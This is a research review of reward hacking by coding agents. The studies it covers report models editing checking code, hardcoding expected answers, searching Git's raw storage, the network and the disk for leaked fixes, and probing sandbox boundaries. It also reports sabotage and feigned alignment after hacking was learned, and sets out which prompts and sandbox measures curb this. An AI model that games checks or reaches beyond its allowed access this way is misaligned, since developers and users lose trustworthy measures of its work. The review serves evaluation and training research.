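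*Countdown-Code* reports that several models learned to cheat from a training set in which only 1.2% of the examples contained cheating, and that later reinforcement learning amplified the habit. The researchers had not added the cheating deliberately. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes changed the code that checked its answer when it couldn't solve an arithmetic puzzle. The researchers kept every solution that passed the check, as many developers do, so their filter let through the solutions that passed by cheating.

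The two worst affected models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated in more than 96% of attempts in the final evaluation. When the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B without the cheating examples, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles correctly, the best result of any method they tried. This is strong evidence that the small share of cheating examples caused the later cheating in that model.

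Other models needed a larger share of cheating examples. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero after training on the same data. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20%, but reached about 80% when the researchers trained it on a smaller set of 2,000 examples, 100 of which cheated. The full set had more cheating examples, roughly 190, but they made up only 1.2% of the data instead of 5%. Two small Qwen models ended at about 19% and 40% with 5% contamination, and at 45–52% with more. The proportion therefore seems to matter more than the number, at least for small models. The comparison between the two sets is less certain, because the larger one also contained far more honest examples.

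The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of short, ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model classified as cheating rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models had learned to change the puzzle or its checking code, but on HumanEval they hardcoded the expected answers, so they seem to have learned something more general than a specific edit to one file.

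Coding data can easily contain this much contamination. Rajan checked SWE-smith data and labelled 6.9% of the tested patches as wrong fixes, although many may have been honest mistakes, which could teach a different lesson from deliberate cheating. Xiaomi's rate of confirmed hacking was below 2%, which is still too high to imitate a model's outputs safely without checking them. When Xiaomi describes the data for its 9-billion-parameter model, it doesn't mention a filter for copied solutions. It offers that model as a shared starting point for further reinforcement learning, so any habit the model had picked up could pass to many other models.

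Developers can't filter such data only by whether solutions pass the tests. They also have to check how each solution was produced, for example with signature searches like General Reasoning's. In *Countdown-Code*, this kind of cleanup was needed only once, before training began.

### The same exposure affects models differently

EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 other types. The two models were about equally able to find the new exploits, but GPT-OSS was much more inclined to use them. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 did so in fewer than 5%.

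GPT-OSS was not more susceptible in every experiment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about three hacks. They then trained the models on contest programming in environments where those hacks worked.

| Experiment | Cheated more readily | Cheated less readily |
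|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI: fine-tuning on exploits | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3 32B |
| *Countdown-Code*: imitating o4-mini, then reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Golechha and colleagues: documents about hacks, then reinforcement learning | Olmo 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
| Yudelson and Ivanov: reinforcement learning alone | GPT-OSS 120B | Kimi K2.5 |

In the UK experiment, both GPT-OSS models failed to learn the hacks from the documents alone, but learned them when the prompt also described them. Yudelson and Ivanov didn't describe any hacks in the prompt, and GPT-OSS 120B still found hacks fairly easily. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied environments and ordered the tasks to encourage exploration, which may explain the difference. If a model resists one leak, a developer can't assume that a related model will resist a different one.

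After training, Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated more often in new environments, especially those that resembled the training tasks. In less familiar ones, they often tried a single exploit and gave up. In a maze task, a model could have exploited the file that calculated the reward, but it often didn't search for it. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned specific tricks more than a general drive to find loopholes.

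### Effects outside coding

Learning to cheat on code may change how a model behaves elsewhere, but studies disagree about how often this happens. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught models about possible hacks, then trained them in the company's real coding environments. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, models that learned to hack also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Golechha and colleagues partly reproduced the experiment with open models and found consistent cheating but inconsistent harm elsewhere. Much of the harm came from one test in which the model could frame a colleague, and in two of the four models, bad behaviour had already increased after they read the documents about hacks, before any reinforcement learning. Yudelson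 and Ivanov used the same six types of evaluation, but didn't teach the models about hacks first, and found essentially no wider misalignment. Their models could still become misaligned, since both did when fine-tuned directly on insecure code. The documents, environments and models all differed between the studies, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

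## Whether finished models keep the shortcut when it no longer works

A model that learned to find leaked fixes during training might keep looking for them in a container that has none. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui tests this on eight finished models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and MiniMax, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Nearly every model searched for the answer, mostly on the harder tasks.

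### Searching for a fix that isn't there

Each model attempted 20 tasks three times. Ten come from the Linux kernel, five from the video library ffmpeg and five from the compiler project LLVM. The tasks don't appear in the public benchmarks, but the repositories are public, so the models' training data may include the fixes.

Gui removed the later commits, pruned Git's database and blocked the network. Every model ran in the same harness with the same instructions, in a planning mode that let it read the code and propose a patch but not edit anything.

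The study ranks searches by how far they go beyond what an engineer would normally look at. At the lowest level, a model uses everyday Git commands to look for later commits, or tries to reach the project's server. At the next level, it reads Git's raw storage for commits that no branch or tag leads to. At the most serious level, it searches the rest of the disk for the hidden tests or a newer copy of the code, or probes the sandbox's boundaries.

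Listing the whole history with `git log --all` counts as honest because developers do it routinely. Reproducing a fix remembered from training also counts as honest, because the agent had that knowledge before the run began.

The table counts the behaviours that Gui flagged in nine of the ten ffmpeg and LLVM tasks. It leaves out a build failure where inspecting the installed packages was part of the task. A task counts if the behaviour appeared in any of the three runs.

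| Model | Tasks with any flagged behaviour (of 9) | Tried the network | Searched Git's raw storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one kernel task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that benchmarks often clone a repository at the base commit and may leave the fix in the clone. It looked for later commits on the remote-tracking branch and in Git's storage, tried to access the network, and searched the disk for another copy of the kernel. When all of this failed, it fell back on its own plan.

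GLM-5.3-Flash behaved differently on an ffmpeg task. It recalled that the project had fixed the bug and tried to download the current source file. When the download failed, it checked that the network was down, looked for later commits, and then worked out a fix from the code.

No model searched on the two simplest tasks, which were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to a list. Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varied between attempts, which identifies tasks that models solve only some of the time. A task that models always fail has no variation, so the study provides little evidence about tasks far beyond the models' ability.

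Some of the labels are too broad. Listing the system's installed libraries or header files is rated at the most serious level, although a C programmer might do it to check what a program can use. Such listings are the only evidence in the table against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one task and GLM-5.3 on another. The read-only mode may also have encouraged searching, since an agent that can't test its patch has more reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

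These problems don't explain the searches for commits without a branch or tag. An engineer fixing a video decoder would rarely expect to find the answer in one. Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the fix.

### Cutting the network and forbidding lookups

A larger experiment confirms that models keep searching for the answer after it is gone. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three open models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, three times each. They removed later commits from every container, switched the network on or off, and in some runs added a rule against looking up solutions. Three language models judged each run by majority vote.

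| Model | Condition | Runs with an attempt | Runs where an attempt helped | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Network on | 60.7% | 43.8% | 80.6% |
| | Network off | 58.7% | 25.2% | 71.2% |
| | Network on, lookups forbidden | 14.2% | 6.0% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Network on | 84.7% | 71.2% | 87.7% |
| | Network off | 83.3% | 23.9% | 75.1% |
| | Network on, lookups forbidden | 9.8% | 4.2% | 75.3% |
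| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Network on | 90.1% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| | Network off | 91.0% | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| | Network on, lookups forbidden | 13.8% | 8.9% | 76.9% |

Turning off the network lowered the scores but hardly changed how often the models tried the shortcut. Many still tried to reach the project's server, and more of them searched the disk. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the share of runs that searched the local history rose from 19.8% to 38.7%, though no such search succeeded in any condition.

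The attempt rates aren't comparable with Gui's results because the definitions differ. Ludwig and colleagues count both `git log --all` and code that the model writes from memory of the original project as attempts. With the network off, nearly all the remaining help came from memory. A sandbox can't remove what a model remembers, so that part of the score may reflect training data more than skill.

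The added rule reduced attempts far more than turning off the network did. It lists the forbidden sources, including the original repository, later commits, local caches and the model's own memory, and includes a warning that using them will disqualify the solution. In METR's 2025 test, a plain "Please do not cheat" had no effect. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the list or the warning caused the difference in results.

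The rule may work less well than the table suggests, because the judges seem to have missed many lookups made under it. Two of the researchers checked the judges on 100 tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. With the network on, they found attempts in 91% of runs without the rule and 33% with it, while the judges reported 96% and 21%. The gap was wider for successful lookups under the rule, which the researchers found in 33% of runs and the judges in 10%. The sample favoured tasks whose outcomes differed between conditions, so these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark.

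Detecting the use of memory is even harder, because the judges have to find it in the model's written reasoning, and a model that knows the rule may reproduce remembered code without mentioning where it came from.

Instructions can also increase the use of a leak. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* describes a prompt that told Qwen models to consult the commit history, including other branches, before editing a file. On SWE-Bench Pro's original containers, this raised Qwen3.6 27B's score by 17.13% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's by 21.12%. The Qwen team had trained Qwen3-Coder-Next with a blocker against fetching fixes, but the model could still use a leak when instructed to consult the history. Removing the later commits lowered Qwen3-Coder-Next's score to 43.39%.

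### Cursor's measurements on an open network

In June 2026, Cursor published a study of how much lookups raise the scores of commercial models. Jain reports that a second model audited 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditing model was given the task and the agent's actions, but not whether the attempt passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix.

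In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file online and copied the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository history. One agent came across a copy of the benchmark that showed both the reference fix and the hidden tests.

Some environments contained hints that a fix existed. In a task about a bug in jq, a tool for processing data files, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

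Cursor then repeated the benchmark with a one-commit repository and a proxy that allowed access only to package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The two results for Opus 4.8 show that it often looked up fixes it didn't need. If 63% of its successes were retrieved, it passed about 55% of the tasks with a lookup and 32% without one. In the sealed version it passed 73%. Assuming it still solved the same 32%, it also solved about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up. Some of those passes could have come from memory or from a newer release in a package registry. Even so, it can't have searched only because it was stuck.

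On SWE-bench Multilingual, the difference between the open and sealed versions varied by model:

| Model and effort setting | Open | Sealed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium | 81.9% | 77.8% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
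| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

The smaller differences are hard to interpret. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which scores varied by up to 6 points across ten runs of the same set-up on SWE-bench Verified. The sealed version could also make honest work harder, since it blocks online documentation as well as fixes.

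Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a code editor, develops its own models and recommends private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench. But the results are also unfavorable to Cursor, whose Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer scored slightly higher than both GPT models in the open version but lower than both in the sealed one. The article doesn't describe any human check of the auditor's labels.

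### Why Claude looks clean in one study and not the other

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in more than half of its attempts in Cursor's study, but Gui found no cheating in 60 runs of the model. Cursor's containers had an open network and some leftover history, while Gui's had neither. This explains why Opus 4.8 couldn't retrieve anything in Gui's study, but not why it didn't try, because Gui also counts attempts that the sandbox blocks. At the rate Cursor found, Opus 4.8 would have tried the web in about 34 of the 60 runs.

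The harness probably accounts for some of the difference. Gui's read-only mode asked for a plan, and a model may try fewer shortcuts when it has permission only to read. Cursor's agents had to produce a patch that passed the tests. Jain also notes that the number of attempts rose when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

The effort setting could also matter. When Cursor sealed the environment, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Multilingual fell by 9.1 points at maximum effort, but by only 4 to 5 points at the low, medium and high settings.

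Gui's definition of honest work may include some searches for an existing fix. In the SWE-bench case that started the public discussion, Claude 4 Sonnet found the fix with `git log --all`. If Opus 4.8 ran the same command in Gui's sandbox, found nothing and moved on, Gui would count the run as clean.

The tasks also differ, and a model's behaviour can change a lot from one set of tasks to another. When Cursor sealed its two benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on each. But according to Rogero, METR found that the same model tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another benchmark, MirrorCode.

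Gui suggests that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users reported in 2025. Cursor's results contradict this for Opus 4.8, but the suggestion is better supported for newer versions. Liu and Han checked SWE-bench Verified runs from before they cut off network access and found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts, compared with 4 of 445 for Claude models.

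Liu and Han write that they later enforced the offline condition through the network instead of the prompt. This suggests that the prompt had told the agents to stay offline. If so, Claude's rate may be low because it followed that instruction, and it might look up more fixes without it.

### Where the habit comes from

Gui's explanation fits what happens during training, where a copied fix earns the same reward as one the model worked out itself. But the study includes no model known to have trained without leaks, so while it can show that the models search for fixes to copy, it can't show that they learned to do this from leaky environments.

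The most direct evidence on the cause comes from *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), which compares training runs with and without repairs to faulty environments. Without repairs, little changed for 50 steps, then exploits spread quickly until they made up most attempts at coding tasks the model hadn't trained on. When the researchers repaired each fault as it surfaced, exploits stayed near zero and the model solved more than twice as many of the new tasks within eight tries.

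This is good evidence that faulty environments can create a habit that carries over to new tasks. It doesn't establish whether the habit lasts once the shortcut stops working. If the new tasks had the same faults as the old ones, the shortcut still worked on them.

*SWE-Master* is the closest thing to a model trained without the leak. Its environment blocked `git log` and `git show` throughout training. When the researchers allowed these commands in an evaluation on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, they flagged attempts to find the fix in 51 runs before reinforcement learning and 28 after. The flagged runs passed about 57% of the time, roughly as often as the rest.

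A model can therefore search for fixes even when its own reinforcement learning never rewarded searching. The tendency may have come from the original Qwen model or from the examples. But searching became about half as common during training in which it never worked. This suggests that rewards in the environment influence how often a model searches, which supports part of Gui's claim.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash searched for the fix on three of the nine tasks in the first table, despite Xiaomi's cleanup and its penalty for copying. This comparison is less useful than it first appears, because the penalty didn't apply to searching and some leaks could have survived the cleanup. General Reasoning found leaks in some of Xiaomi's coding tasks, and Gui cites a 2026 post by the evaluation company Vals AI that puts the share that leak the answer at two-thirds.

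Models from different developers could also behave similarly because of their pretraining text. Programmers publish instructions for recovering lost commits, and users have discussed the SWE-bench leak openly since 2025. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's remark about how benchmarks clone repositories could as easily come from such a discussion as from a training environment. Memorised code from a project's later versions also reveals to a model that there is something to find, as it did for GLM-5.3-Flash. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on what the text contains, not on an experiment.

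Models can also learn the habit from one another's outputs, as Avalon-M1-Mini could have from GLM-5.2. *SWE-Master* likewise used GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 to produce examples of how to navigate code. The habit could still have begun in a leaky environment, but if some of the eight models that search learned it from other models, they are evidence of fewer than eight separate cases.

Ordinary resourcefulness could produce the same behaviour. An agent asked to fix a known bug has good reason to check whether someone else has fixed it. Outside coding benchmarks, NIST found agents looking up published solutions to security puzzles, where the goal is to find a secret piece of text. Only the two most recent and capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, solved puzzles this way, and GPT-5 succeeded more often.

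The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models search more, which they should if resourcefulness were the whole explanation. Cursor's results rise with each Claude version but not with the GPT models. Rogero cites the benchmarks ImpossibleBench, where more capable models generally cheat more, except for Claude models, and SpecBench, where more capable models cheat less.

The effect of an explicit rule is easier to explain if the models treat lookups as allowed until someone forbids them. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because training could also have taught them to search only when the instructions don't rule it out.

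The type of search is a better clue to where the behavior came from. Looking online for an existing fix needs no special explanation, but searching Git's raw storage for a commit that no branch or tag points to makes sense mainly if the searcher suspects that a benchmark builder left one there. Such searches are the best evidence in Gui's study that the models learned from environments like these, though a model could also have got the idea from reading about such environments.

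### What differences between models can show

The differences show that a capable agent can attempt hard tasks without searching. Opus 4.8 attempted all 20 of Gui's tasks without searching, apart from inspecting a package, which one task required. Kimi K2.7 Code had no flagged behaviour in the nine tasks counted above.

These results are much weaker evidence about the cause. Developers used different environments, cleaned them to different degrees and took examples from different models, and any of these differences could make one model search more than another. Models from the same developer can also differ. Kimi K3 searched on three of the nine tasks and Kimi K2.7 Code on none, while the two MiniMax models searched on the same eight.

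Rankings can reverse between benchmarks. Ludwig and colleagues also tested their three models on DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks from 91 repositories. With the network on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest attempt rate of the three on SWE-bench Multilingual, at 60.7%, but the highest on DeepSWE, at 89.1%. GLM-5.3-Flash's rate was 84.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 55.5% on DeepSWE. A difference between models on one benchmark may therefore reflect the tasks as much as their training.

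With the network on, shortcuts helped in 6.2% to 17.4% of runs on DeepSWE, compared with 43.8% to 79.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The models still tried them in more than half of the DeepSWE runs, so they seem to search for shortcuts even where they are unlikely to find any.

A better test of Gui's claim would compare copies of one model that differ only in their training environments. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* has already trained such copies, one with the environments' faults left in and others with them repaired. Running these copies on Gui's sealed tasks would show whether the first keeps searching when there is nothing to find, and whether repairing the environments prevented the habit.
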